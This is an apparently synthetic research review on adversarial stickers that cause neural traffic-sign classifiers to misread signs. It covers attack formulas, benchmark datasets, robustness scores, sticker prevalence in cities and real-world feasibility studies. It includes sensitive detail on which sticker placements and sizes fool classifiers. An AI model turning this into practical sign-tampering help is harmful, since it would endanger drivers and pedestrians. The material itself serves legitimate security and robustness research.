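# Adversarial stickers on traffic signs: how position, size and orientation affect sign recognition

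## How a recognition model reads a sign and how a sticker can change the answer

Traffic sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in camera images and identifying them. Automated cars need it, and driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars have offered it for more than a decade. Neural networks now do nearly all of it. They are accurate on clean images, but a small sticker on the face of a sign can make them misidentify it while a driver still reads it easily. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, point out that only the camera can read a sign, so a laser scanner cannot make up for the camera's mistake.

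The research began with images on a computer. About a decade ago Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny computed changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it. Such pictures became known as "adversarial examples". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the famous case of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon. In 2017 the work moved to physical objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, and Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker meant to fool a network from anywhere in a scene in *Adversarial Patch*.

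### From camera frame to class name

Sign recognition systems usually have two stages. A detector searches the whole camera frame for regions that look like signs, and a classifier then names each region. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) built a simple version in *DARTS*. Their detector smooths a video frame, extracts the edges and searches them for circles. The program crops each circle, resizes the crop to the classifier's fixed input size and passes it on. The classifier returns a confidence for every class. If the highest confidence clears a threshold, the program accepts that class; otherwise it discards the crop as a false alarm.

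The resizing matters because it can leave little detail in the image. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, trained one classifier on inputs of 299 by 299 pixels and another on inputs of 32 by 32. At the smaller size, a sticker one fifth as wide as the sign is about six pixels across, and the digits of a speed limit are not much bigger.

Cropping also affects how often a sticker works. Eykholt's group first cropped every photograph by hand, so that the sign was in the same position as in the images used to compute the sticker. When they switched to looser, partly random crops, the share of photographs classified as the attacker's chosen class fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on another. Most of the remaining photographs were still misclassified, but as other classes.

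Some systems merge the two stages into a sign detector that finds and names signs in one pass. A more recent approach uses vision-language models, general systems that take an image and reply in text, without a fixed list of classes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests these models on 30 UK signs at visibility levels from 100% down to 10%. The sticker studies deal almost entirely with the older design, which chooses from a fixed list.

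That list has a consequence. For each class $c$ the classifier first computes a raw score $z_c$, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into confidences:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The confidences always add up to 1, so one class's confidence can rise only if others fall. Unless the designers add a class for "none of these", the network divides the full 1 among sign types even when the crop shows a company logo. Sitawarin and colleagues exploited this by altering logos until the classifier labelled them as traffic signs with high confidence. It is safer to treat confidence as a measure of how far one class outscores the others on the list than as the probability that the answer is right.

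### A stickered image as a formula

Most of the image-based studies use some version of one equation:

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot T(s)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, a grid of pixel values, and $x'$ is the same image with the sticker on it. The transform $T$ scales the sticker's picture $s$, rotates it and moves it to its place on the grid. The mask $M$ is a grid the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the sticker lies and a 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula therefore replaces the original pixels with the sticker's where $M$ is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. *PAD* (2024), a paper on defences, uses almost exactly this formula, and Brown and colleagues write the same operation as a single function of patch, image, location and transformation.

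The sticker's placement (position, size and rotation) affects both $M$ and $T$ in the equation. Moving the sticker shifts the block of ones and the picture together, and enlarging it adds ones to the block. The effect of rotation depends on the sticker. Rotating a plain round dot changes nothing, rotating a plain rectangle changes which parts of the sign it covers, and rotating a printed sticker also changes the pattern that the classifier receives.

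Coverage is the number of ones on the face of the sign divided by the number of pixels on that face. A square sticker whose side is one fifth of the diameter of a round sign covers roughly 5% of the sign, because the sticker's area is 0.04 of the square that encloses the sign and the disc fills about 0.785 of that square. Doubling the sticker's side raises coverage to about 20%. Papers differ in what they report as size, which is easy to miss. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, give a sticker's width and height as percentages of the sign's size, so a "50% by 50%" sticker hides about a quarter of the sign's enclosing rectangle.

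Two kinds of attacker vary different parts of the equation. With an ordinary sticker, $s$ is fixed and the attacker can search only over placements. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) took this approach with real stickers in *Adversarial Sticker*, reasoning that printing distorts colours but has little effect on position or angle. With a computed patch, the attacker optimises $s$, often after fixing the mask.

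The equation does not include viewing angle. The camera photographs the sign after the sticker is already on it, so a slanted view transforms the whole of $x'$, sign and sticker together. Unlike rotating the sticker, changing the viewing angle does not change how the sticker lies on the sign. From 60 degrees off the perpendicular, the sign and sticker both look half as wide and fill half as many pixels, but the sticker still covers nearly the same fraction of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues' method, RP2, accounts for viewing angle with an alignment function that turns the sticker in the image whenever the sign turns.

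A claim that an attack is "robust to rotation" can therefore mean different things. Brown and colleagues computed their patch over random rotations of the sticker itself, but still recommended keeping the printed version within 20 degrees of upright. Berghoff and colleagues rotated whole training images by up to 15 degrees, which is closer to a tilted camera or a crooked signpost.

What the equation leaves out is everything physical about a sticker: glare, shadow, a peeling edge, a printer that cannot reproduce the computed colour.

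### Hiding a feature and adding evidence

A sticker can cause an error by hiding part of the sign (the equation's first term) or by putting something new in its place (the second term).

Removal works because road signs resemble each other by design. A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign share the red ring, the white disc and the zero, and differ only in one digit. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues analysed the errors that several classifiers made on images of German signs that nobody had attacked. In most of these errors, the classifiers recognised the shape but misread the number or icon, confusing one speed limit with another or one triangular danger sign with another. In the best system, a committee of neural networks, a single physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, caused more than 15% of all errors. The committee failed on photographs so overexposed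 that the sign's yellow centre had mostly disappeared. People find that sign easy because no other has its shape. Reflections and graffiti caused a few more of the committee's errors, again on images that people read easily. A sticker over a digit deliberately hides detail that the classifier needs, much as overexposure did in these photographs.

A sticker can also add evidence for a wrong class without hiding any of the object. Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the network classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid their printed sticker on the table, with the banana still in plain view, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tested this more strictly by placing a computed square near a corner of the image, where it covered about 2% of the pixels and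 was unlikely to touch the main object. In 79% of their trials, the network gave the chosen wrong class with at least 90% confidence. However, those squares contained values that no screen or printer can produce, and each was made for one image. When Karmon and colleagues used only displayable colours and designed a single square to work on many images, the figure dropped to 28%.

It is less clear why this works than the demonstrations suggest. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier has to pick out the most salient item in a picture, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. This has some support, since a picture of an actual toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the patch. Karmon and colleagues tested the idea by computing which pixels would have to change to undo the error. If the patch dominated everything else in the picture, most of those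 pixels should have been inside it. Many were outside, and in some images almost none were in the patch. This counts against the simple salience explanation but does not provide an alternative.

A computed patch's sensitivity to position depends a good deal on how it was computed. In the same experiments, a square that Karmon and colleagues computed for one exact location stopped working when they shifted it by a single pixel. Squares they computed over random locations reached 90% confidence at 83% of the positions tried, again with values outside the displayable range.

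An invented example shows how each mechanism changes a classifier's output. Suppose the classifier has only three classes and the true sign is a 30 km/h limit. Each cell gives the raw score, then the confidence.

| | 30 km/h | 80 km/h | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 5.0 → 86.7% | 3.0 → 11.7% | 1.0 → 1.6% |
| Sticker hides part of the "3" | 2.8 → 41.9% | 3.0 → 51.2% | 1.0 → 6.9% |
| Sticker adds evidence for "Stop" | 5.0 → 17.8% | 3.0 → 2.4% | 6.5 → 79.8% |

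In the second row, only the true class's score has fallen, and the runner-up wins with 51% confidence. In the third row, the true class's score is unchanged, but its confidence drops from 87% to 18% because another class's score has risen and the confidences must add up to 1. A fall in confidence for the right answer therefore cannot show which mechanism was at work. A 60% threshold would discard the second row's answer, leaving the car with no recognized sign, but would accept the third row's wrong answer.

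A real sticker is opaque and coloured, so it both hides part of the sign and adds visual information. Etim and Szefer put plain black and white rectangles on Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. With a single black rectangle, confidence in the wrong class rose as the rectangle grew, as one would expect if it hid more of the sign. With a single white one, confidence rose and then fell. The wrong answer was most often "pedestrian crossing", but if the rectangles only removed information, one would expect each sign to be mistaken for signs that look like it. Perhaps even a blank rectangle resembles part of a pedestrian crossing sign, but Etim and Szefer treated the classifier as a black box and offer no explanation, and three images on one classifier are only weak evidence. A cleaner test would compare a patterned sticker with a blank one in the same placement and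 attribute only the difference to the pattern.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack is called targeted if it aims for one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and the success rates for the two can differ widely. Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a Right Turn sign so that the classifier would answer "Stop", then photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The classifier answered "Stop" for eleven photographs, a targeted success rate of 73%. It answered "Yield" or "Added Lane" for the other four, so the untargeted rate was 100%. The untargeted rate may matter more to a passenger. The classifier's confidence in its top answer was often low, at worst 13%, and a system with a confidence threshold like the one in *DARTS* might have reported no sign at all in some of these cases, which is also a failure but a different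 one from reporting a stop sign.

The attack success rate needs a careful denominator. Eykholt and colleagues count only images that the classifier reads correctly without the sticker:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x'_i) = t\,\}}{\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i\,\}}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y_i$ the true class of image $i$ and $t$ the attacker's chosen class. For an untargeted attack, $f(x'_i) \neq y_i$ replaces $f(x'_i) = t$. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean images right and a sticker makes it misread 63 of those 90, the attack's success rate is 70%. Counting every wrong answer among the 100 stickered images could give 73%, because it would include errors that the classifier made without the sticker. The robustness score measures correct readings instead, and it is stricter on the model because an image counts only if the classifier reads it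 correctly under every change tested.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and internal weights, and can calculate how each pixel of the sticker affects each score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only try stickers and see what the model outputs. Some papers use "black-box" more strictly. Sitawarin and colleagues allow their black-box attacker no queries, so the attacker must rely on transfer, which means building the attack on their own model and hoping it also works on the target. They argue that the white-box case is also worth studying because someone could buy or rent the car, query its classifier and train a close copy.

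An attack is usually less effective on a model other than the one it was computed on. Brown and colleagues computed one patch on four networks, tested it on a fifth, and found that it had to be much larger to succeed reliably than a patch for a white-box attack on a single image at a single location. A high white-box success rate is therefore fairly weak evidence that an attack would work on a car whose model the attacker has never had access to.

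### GTSRB and LISA

Most of the results in this field come from two image collections. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. Stallkamp and colleagues took the images from about ten hours of daytime driving video recorded in Germany in 2010. Each image shows one sign with a narrow border, so the recognition model doesn't have to find the sign in a larger scene. The images are less varied than their number suggests. Each physical sign appears in 30 frames from a single drive past it, so the training set contains only about 1,300 different signs. A third of all the images show speed limit signs.

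Recognizing signs in clean images is close to a solved problem. People classified an average of 98.84% of the test images correctly, and the best network in the original competition reached 99.46%. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which runs the benchmark, lists a later network at 99.71%.

UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* is the smaller American counterpart. It has 7,855 annotations covering 47 sign types on 6,610 video frames. Some frames are greyscale, and the smallest signs measure six pixels by six. Some types are so rare that a classifier can hardly learn them, so studies usually keep the 16 most common, though Eykholt and colleagues kept 17. On these they trained LISA-CNN, which has three convolutional layers and one further layer and reaches 91% accuracy on its test images. Later attack studies, including Etim and Szefer's, reused this network.

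Their second network, GTSRB-CNN, reaches 95.7% accuracy on a modified version of the German data. They had no German stop sign to photograph, so they replaced the German stop signs in the data with American ones. A plain linear classifier had already scored 95.68% on the original German test set in 2011. The two standard target networks in sticker research were therefore already much less accurate than the best sign classifiers when the attacks on them first appeared, and their failure rates may not apply to stronger models.

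## Stickers on city signs and the case for a realistic threat

Eykholt and colleagues made some of their stop-sign stickers look like graffiti, so that a casual observer would ignore them. That works only where people are used to seeing marked-up signs. The case for a realistic threat begins there and has four premises, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Stickers on city signs are common, so one more draws little notice. This needs a count of stickered signs as a share of all signs, and some measure of how long a new sticker stays up.
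2. Placing a sticker is cheap and needs no access to the car. This needs the attacker's whole cost, including the work of designing the sticker and the risk of getting caught.
3. Recognition models misread some stickered signs. This needs tests of the same sign with and without a sticker, on models like those in use.
4. A misreading can change how a car drives. This needs tests on complete cars, because a car may also consult a map or remember an earlier sign.

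A single sticker must meet all four conditions. A football sticker is cheap and unremarkable, but nobody designed it to fool a model. A computed patch is more likely to fool one, but it takes skill to make and may look odd on a sign. Evidence about football stickers in Berlin and computed patches in a laboratory does not establish a threat unless the same sticker can be cheap and unremarkable and also fool a model.

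### How many signs carry stickers

Berghoff and colleagues remark that stickers are not uncommon in metropolitan areas, and *What happens when AI gets confused* (Fraunhofer IKS, 2021) counts a sticker on a give way sign among the normal sights on the road. Few road authorities have figures on how common stickers are, and those that keep records often group them with bullet holes and paint.

The best count comes from Utah, where a survey vehicle photographed more than 97,000 signs on state routes and interstates in 2012. *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) reports damage on almost 7% of them and vandalism on about 1.5%. The vandalism rate was 0.88% for urban signs and 2.15% for rural ones, which weakens an argument based on city signs. *Effects of Climate and Location on Traffic Signs Deterioration* (Khalilikhah,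 2013), an earlier term paper on the same data, lists 402 signs with stickers recorded as the fault, about 0.4% of the total, and 245 with graffiti.

These figures are probably too low for a city centre. The survey recorded one fault per sign, so a bent sign with a sticker on it may appear only as bent. The vehicle drove at freeway speed, and the operator reviewing the photographs could easily have missed something small. The severity ratings may be more useful than the totals. The survey rated 367 of the 402 stickered signs "fair" and 35 "poor", whereas it rated 241 of the 245 graffitied signs "poor". Most of the recorded stickers were therefore fairly mild damage, the kind that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would imitate.

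Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019) gives a much higher figure, with one in ten Iowa signs vandalised each year. The university states this as a belief and cites no survey. It also says about 80% of the vandalised signs are on roads with little traffic. The Iowa and Utah figures are hard to compare because Iowa's is a yearly rate, while Utah's is a snapshot of signs that crews had not yet repaired.

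The fullest source on city streets is Senat von Berlin's *Aufkleber und Verkehrsschilder* (2026), the Berlin government's answer to a member of the state parliament in May 2026. Berlin keeps no citywide count. The central district of Mitte estimates about 500 sticker-damaged signs a year, and Pankow receives about 700 reports a year. Treptow-Köpenick had about ten reports in six months, and Neukölln found none among its complaints for 2025 and 2026. Neukölln is a dense inner-city district, so its signs are unlikely to be free of stickers, but its complaints system has no category for them. The differences between districts probably reflect how residents complain and how officials file the complaints more than the condition of the signs.

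Four of the twelve districts see the problem growing. The Senate adds that stickers in the colours of the football clubs Hertha BSC and Union Berlin are often not just on the post but on the face of the sign, where they can cover a digit or a symbol.

Figures from other cities are incomplete. Hingerl (2020), the head of Munich's building department, names stickers as the most frequent soiling on the city's roughly one million traffic signs in *Reinigung von Verkehrs- und Straßenschildern*. Hamburg is a larger city, yet Stadtreinigung Hamburg's *kehrseite* (2022) puts its total at about 200,000, so the two cities must be counting different things. Hamburg's cleaners cleaned more than 70,000 signs in a 2019 pilot, but many of these may have been dirty rather than stickered. The small Bavarian town of Osterhofen spends about €50,000 a year on stickered signs, according to idowa's *Aufkleber-Wahnsinn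 bei Verkehrsschildern*. In Whangārei, New Zealand, contractors fixed 532 defaced signs in less than a year, the Northern Advocate reported, and many were give way signs that somebody had altered to make the same rude joke.

None of the city figures includes both the number of stickered signs and the total number of signs, so the share with stickers cannot be calculated. Stickered signs are common in the sense that people in parts of Berlin or Munich see them routinely, but the one large survey suggests that most signs are clean. Routine sightings are enough for an attacker if the target sign is in a neighbourhood where stickers are normal.

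### Accident and attack

A sticker can also cause a misreading that nobody intended. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, a consumer page from Germany's federal office for information security, says that attackers can exploit situations for which developers never trained or tested a system, and that a system can also misinterpret such a situation by accident.

The risk of accidental misreadings depends on the average misreading rate across all the stickers that people put up for their own reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of signs carry a sticker and that 2% of those stickers cause a misreading. A car that passes 500 signs a day would then misread about one sign every ten days, and a fleet of 10,000 such cars would misread about a thousand signs a day.

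A model's average error rate hardly matters to an attacker, who chooses the sign, the sticker and the placement, and can try many combinations on a computer first. Even if the model copes with 999 of every 1,000 stickers in Berlin, the attacker can pick the one that makes it fail. A test with randomly placed stickers therefore estimates how often stickers cause errors by accident, provided they resemble real ones, but gives little indication of what a deliberate search could find.

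Ordinary stickers on city signs can cause recognition errors by accident, and they also give an attacker cover. Passers-by are used to seeing them, and an investigator who finds a band sticker on a sign after a crash cannot easily tell why it is there.

According to the Senat von Berlin, a sign binds drivers under German law only as long as an average road user can still recognise what it orders. If a sticker confuses only a car's camera, the speed limit stays in force, so a car that misreads the sign and drives too fast is breaking a valid limit. The Senate also considers stickers on right-of-way signs less dangerous, because people recognise those signs by their shape. This may not hold for machines, since the best system in Stallkamp and colleagues' tests had trouble with one such sign.

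### What a sticker costs the attacker

An ordinary sticker costs next to nothing, and putting one up takes no knowledge of the car or its software. The risk of punishment is also small in practice. Putting a sticker on a sign in Berlin is at least an administrative offence and can be a crime, either property damage or dangerous interference with traffic, but the districts report that most culprits are not identified.

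The height of a sign is a modest obstacle to anyone who wants to put a sticker on it. In Utah, Khalilikhah and Heaslip found vandalism on 2.46% of signs mounted five to seven feet above the road and on only 0.12% of those above ten feet. Anti-sticker coatings are another obstacle. Mitte uses signs with a protective film in its worst spots, and the film stops most ordinary stickers, though not stronger glue or spray paint. Cost limits the spread of these signs, and Steglitz-Zehlendorf, another Berlin district, says it cannot afford them everywhere. In 2020, Munich was using its coated signs only where a sign does not have to reflect headlights, such as for parking. The second premise therefore holds for ordinary stickers with little qualification.

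For computed patches, the effort lies in the design. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the European AI conference ECAI in 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked how hard it would be to carry out a published sign attack. They split feasibility into reproducibility, which is whether a competent outsider can get the published result again, and applicability, which is whether the attack still works after the patch is printed, stuck on a sign and photographed. They tested the white-box version of GRAPHITE, a method that computes a patch, trims away the parts that contribute least, and repeats until the attack stops working.

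The digital result was hard to reproduce because some settings appeared only in the code, which itself needed repairs. Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version and tested it on ten classes from GTSRB. They measured the share of simulated changes, such as shifts in lighting and viewpoint, under which the attack still succeeded.

| Test | Share of simulated changes under which the attack succeeded |
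|---|---|
| Original GRAPHITE result | 77.5% |
| Own version, same set of changes | 75.4% |
| Own version, a different set of changes | 55.0% |

The drop in the last row suggests that the method had partly fitted its patches to the particular changes used in its own test. A separate experiment simulated printing a patch, sticking it on a sign and photographing it. The attack's success rate started at 70%. A change of perspective lowered it to 23%, and combinations of changes in perspective, brightness and colour and a five-degree rotation of the patch lowered it to 7–18%.

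Then they printed patches on ordinary office paper and fixed them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting did little to weaken the attack, but a small change in the camera's angle could decide whether it worked. This test was qualitative and did not produce a success rate. Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that, with expertise but limited time, they could not find a reliable way to produce robust physical patches, and that doing so on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge.

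Their result is good evidence that a bored teenager will not do this with published code, but weaker evidence about a determined group, since they tried one attack and did not spend long on it. Much of their effort went into programming, which takes considerably less effort now than in 2023, but the problems they had with printers, cameras and handling remain. If someone did find a patch that worked despite sloppy printing and placement, others could copy it for the price of a sticker.

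The white-box setting is also a problem for the second premise, because an attacker with no access to the car must either get a copy of the model elsewhere or rely on a patch that transfers from another model. Hamon and Junklewitz themselves note that somebody might get a similar effect by modifying a sign at random. If so, the attacker would have no need to design an adversarial patch.

### Why not just take the sign down?

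Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) take this point much further in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They criticize a large body of work on defending models against small changes to images, which researchers justify on security grounds. The stop sign was perhaps the most common example in that work, so they ask what someone who wanted to cause a crash at a junction would do. That person could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and on every model.

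In the second half of the objection, Gilmer and colleagues argue that designers have to build cars that stay safe when sign recognition fails, whether or not anyone attacks it. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with speed limits printed on them. No detector is perfect even on clean signs.

The argument from effort is strong against computed patches, and the ECAI study supports it. It is much weaker against ordinary stickers, which are at least as easy to put up as a bag. The argument from missing signs is also incomplete, because missing a sign and misreading one cause different failures. A car that detects no sign can fall back on a map or the last limit it read, but a car that reads a 30 sign as 80, possibly with high confidence, needs some other reason to doubt the reading. Gilmer and colleagues would presumably answer that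 the printed shirts already force designers to provide such a reason. That is a sound demand, but whether designers have met it has to be checked on actual cars.

The usual reply to the objection is that people notice a missing sign but may not notice a sticker, so the sticker can keep working for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtler attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer, but they found no convincing case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could see.

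Official procedures give the reply some support. City of Minneapolis' *Traffic sign issue* tells residents to call the emergency number if a stop sign is down, use the sign repair form if graffiti covers a sign completely, and use the ordinary graffiti form if it covers only part of the sign. In Berlin, a crew can come the same day for an acute danger, while lesser faults wait for routine maintenance. The district of Lichtenberg has no money to remove stickers unless they endanger traffic or show banned symbols, so a sticker that leaves the sign readable to people could stay up in Lichtenberg for a long time.

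Other evidence counts against the reply. In a Florida case that Iowa State University describes, vandals took down a stop sign, and hours later three teenagers drove into the junction in front of a truck and died. The sign was lying by the roadside. Regular users of a road may notice that a sign is missing, but a driver new to the road would not know there had been one. Replacing a missing sign can also take time. *Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety*, a notice from the state's transportation department, reports that of 476 signs due for replacement in north-west Wyoming in 2024–25, 55 were missing and 53 vandalised.

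People do notice some stickers. In Prince Rupert, Canada, stickers made stop signs read "Stop Harper", after the then prime minister, and HuffPost Canada (2015) reported that the city had taken down six of the signs. Pankow's 700 reports a year must also come from people who noticed something. In the Berlin district of Tempelhof-Schöneberg, inspectors walk the main roads every two weeks and the side streets every two months, which limits how long a sticker can stay up if they treat it as a fault.

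The stickers in Prince Rupert and the altered signs in Whangārei carried messages that people could read. A plain sticker or a club crest gives a passer-by much less reason to report it. The reply is therefore plausible for a small, ordinary sticker in a neighbourhood full of them, but doubtful for a large patterned patch on an otherwise clean sign. It also doesn't adequately address one of the options that Gilmer and colleagues list, a convincing picture of a different sign. A false speed limit that looks official would mislead both the camera and the drivers, and might well stay up longer than a sticker.

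So far, the claim that one more sticker draws little notice rests on maintenance rules and a few anecdotes. Cities that log complaints with dates and photographs, as Berlin does, could easily collect direct evidence by comparing how long missing signs and stickered signs go unreported.

The objection that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over doesn't apply to stickers placed with no intent to fool a car. People who put football stickers on speed limit signs aren't choosing between that and knocking the signs over, but a passing car's recognition system still has to classify the sign correctly.

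## Tests that move, resize and turn a sticker on sign images

The easiest way to find out whether a classifier misidentifies signs with stickers is to edit photographs of clean ones. A program takes an image that the classifier identifies correctly, draws a sticker on it and runs the classifier again, then does the same for other positions, sizes and angles. No real signs need stickers, so no drivers are put at risk, and a computer can test thousands of placements that would take weeks on a street. It is harder to summarize thousands of right and wrong answers in a single figure, and two groups can run much the same test but publish figures that mean quite different things.

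### One sticker on two German classifiers

Berghoff and colleagues, from the BSI and the Zurich company LatticeFlow, tested stickers alongside many other problems that can affect a sign or a camera, including noise, blur, tilt and bad light. According to BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the 2020 case study behind this work was the office's first investigation of how far the reliability of AI can be tested in different environmental conditions. A mathematical proof would be stronger than a test, but proof methods could not handle networks of this size, and even proving that a small network is reliable on rotated images was hard.

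They trained two classifiers on GTSRB, both based on an image network called Inception-v3. The "pre-trained" one was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then on the signs. It takes 299-pixel input and reaches 99.0% accuracy. The "self-trained" one is a smaller version trained only on the sign images. It takes 32-pixel input and reaches 97.4%. During training, they randomly cropped and rotated the images, shifted their colours slightly and made some of them grey, but did not add stickers.

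In the sticker test, the program put one sticker on each sign and varied the sticker's position, size and orientation. An image counts toward the robustness scores only if it passed every change tried.

| Change to the image | Self-trained | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation of the whole image | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Brightness, same change everywhere | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
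| A limited number of pixels, changed freely | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Brightness, different changes in different parts | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker | 33.8% | 27.2% |

The pre-trained classifier thus misclassified almost three quarters of the images in at least one sticker placement. Berghoff and colleagues call the sticker scores "very low indeed" and consider it audacious to use such brittle models where safety depends on them.

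The rotation scores come from turning the whole picture with no sticker on it, so they don't show how much a sticker's angle matters.

In the brightness tests, both classifiers performed well when the whole image became uniformly lighter or darker. When some parts could brighten while others darkened, as happens with shadows and reflections, the self-trained classifier's score fell by more than 56 points and the pre-trained one's by about 40. A sticker also changes only part of the image. Training explains some of this pattern, since the classifiers were trained on rotated and recoloured images but never on stickered ones. Berghoff and colleagues note that robustness depends partly on what the training images contained.

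Accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to the sticker result. The pre-trained classifier did better in every row of the table except the last, the sticker test, where it did worse. It also did far worse in a test that allowed a small change to every pixel, scoring 2.1% against the other classifier's 53.5%. Berghoff and colleagues attribute differences between the two classifiers partly to their structure and input resolution, but do not specifically explain the sticker result.

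They add that they had very limited resources for training, and that car makers' models should be more robust on average. This expectation is reasonable, but they had no car maker's model to test it on. A maker that trains on millions of road images will by chance have some that show stickers, but it is hard to guess whether those are enough to help.

### What the robustness score counts

Let $\Theta$ be the set of placements that a program tries, and $x_i^{\theta}$ the image $x_i$ with the sticker in placement $\theta$. With $f$ for the classifier and $y_i$ for the true class, as before, the robustness score is

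$$R = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i^{\theta}) = y_i \text{ for every } \theta \in \Theta\,\}}{\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i\,\}}$$

One misreading disqualifies an image, and forty more make no difference, so a low score is easy to mistake for a high error rate.

Suppose a program tries 50 placements on each of 100 signs, and the classifier misreads 100 of the 5,000 images. A random placement on a random sign then fools the classifier 2% of the time. But the robustness score, the share of signs the classifier reads correctly in every placement, could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how the errors are spread across the signs.

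| Where the 100 misreadings fall | Signs that pass all 50 placements | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| One on each sign | 0 | 0% |
| Scattered at random | about 36 | about 36% |
| All on the same two signs | 98 | 98% |

In the top row, a classifier that classifies 98% of stickered images correctly gets the worst possible score. The score in the middle row is close to the self-trained classifier's real score of 33.8%. The match is a coincidence, since the numbers in the table are invented, but it shows that a classifier can get a score like this even when stickers rarely cause errors.

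In general, if $n$ is the number of placements and $q$ the share of stickered images that the classifier misreads, then

$$\frac{1 - R}{n} \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - R$$

The lower limit applies when each failing image fails in only one placement, and the upper limit when it fails in all of them. For the pre-trained classifier, $1 - R$ is 72.8%. With 50 placements, a random sticker could fool it between 1.5% and 72.8% of the time, and with 1,000 placements the lower limit would drop to 0.07%. The article does not give the number of placements tried, and it refers to a longer technical report from 2020 for the exact limits of each test. A car maker cannot work out from the published score alone how often ordinary stickers would cause errors by accident.

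The number of placements also affects comparisons within the table. Trying one more placement can lower the score but never raise it. Rotating an image varies only the angle, while placing a sticker varies four quantities (two for position and one each for size and angle). A search through four quantities has many more chances to find a failure, so the sticker score would probably be lower than the rotation score even if a typical sticker did no more harm than a typical rotation. The same goes for uneven brightness. I would be surprised if this explained the whole gap between 99.5% and 27.2%, but nobody can work out its share from the scores.

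A large enough sticker over the "3" on a 30 km/h sign makes the limit unreadable to people too, so a driver could make the same mistake as the classifier. The article reports no check of whether people could still read every stickered image. A fair score would leave out the images that people cannot read.

The score is more informative about a deliberate attack. An attacker who could choose any of the tested placements for each image would have fooled the pre-trained classifier on 72.8% of the images. Berghoff and colleagues say their tests mainly cover naturally occurring changes, and they expect specialised attacks to lower robustness further. However, the 72.8% may overstate what one real sticker could do, because the worst placement may differ between photographs, while a real sticker stays in one place as the car approaches.

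The sticker score combines position, size and orientation, so it cannot show which of them matters most. Berghoff and colleagues suggest replacing such combined scores with plots of robustness across the full range of each change. For stickers, these plots would show whether failures occur mostly when the sticker is near the digits, or only when it exceeds a certain size.

### Black and white rectangles in a hundred sizes

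Etim and Szefer come closer to such a plot, at least for size, though with far fewer images. They looked for a "universal" sticker that would work in the same spot on any sign. Without a sticker, LISA-CNN read their stop, yield and merge signs correctly, with confidences of 85%, 89% and 77%. A program found the area the three signs had in common and tried a plain rectangle at the possible positions inside it. The rectangle's width and height each ranged from 5% to 50% of the sign's size in steps of five percentage points, giving 100 combinations for each colour.

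For every size, the program kept the position with the highest average confidence in the wrong class. The most effective single black sticker measured 40 by 50 and reached an average of 80.24%. It covers about a fifth of the rectangle that encloses the sign. The paper's text describes these averages as confidence in the "correctly classified" sign, but that must be a mistake, because the tables concern wrong classes.

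| Stickers | Best size | Stop | Yield | Merge | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black | 40 × 50 | 86.85% | 65.44% | 88.42% | 80.24% |
| One white | 25 × 35 | 37.79% | read correctly | 90.49% | 42.76% |
| Two black | 25 × 45 | 60.67% | 55.24% | 75.27% | 63.73% |
| Black, then white | 10 × 50 | 49.17% | 23.70% | 95.41% | 56.09% |
| White, then black | 25 × 45 | 67.25% | 58.87% | 87.05% | 70.39% |
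| Two white | 25 × 50 | 25.98% | read correctly | 91.50% | 39.16% |

The white sticker's average needs some care. It did not fool the classifier on the yield sign, and Etim and Szefer counted that sign as zero:

$$\frac{37.79 + 0 + 90.49}{3} = 42.76$$

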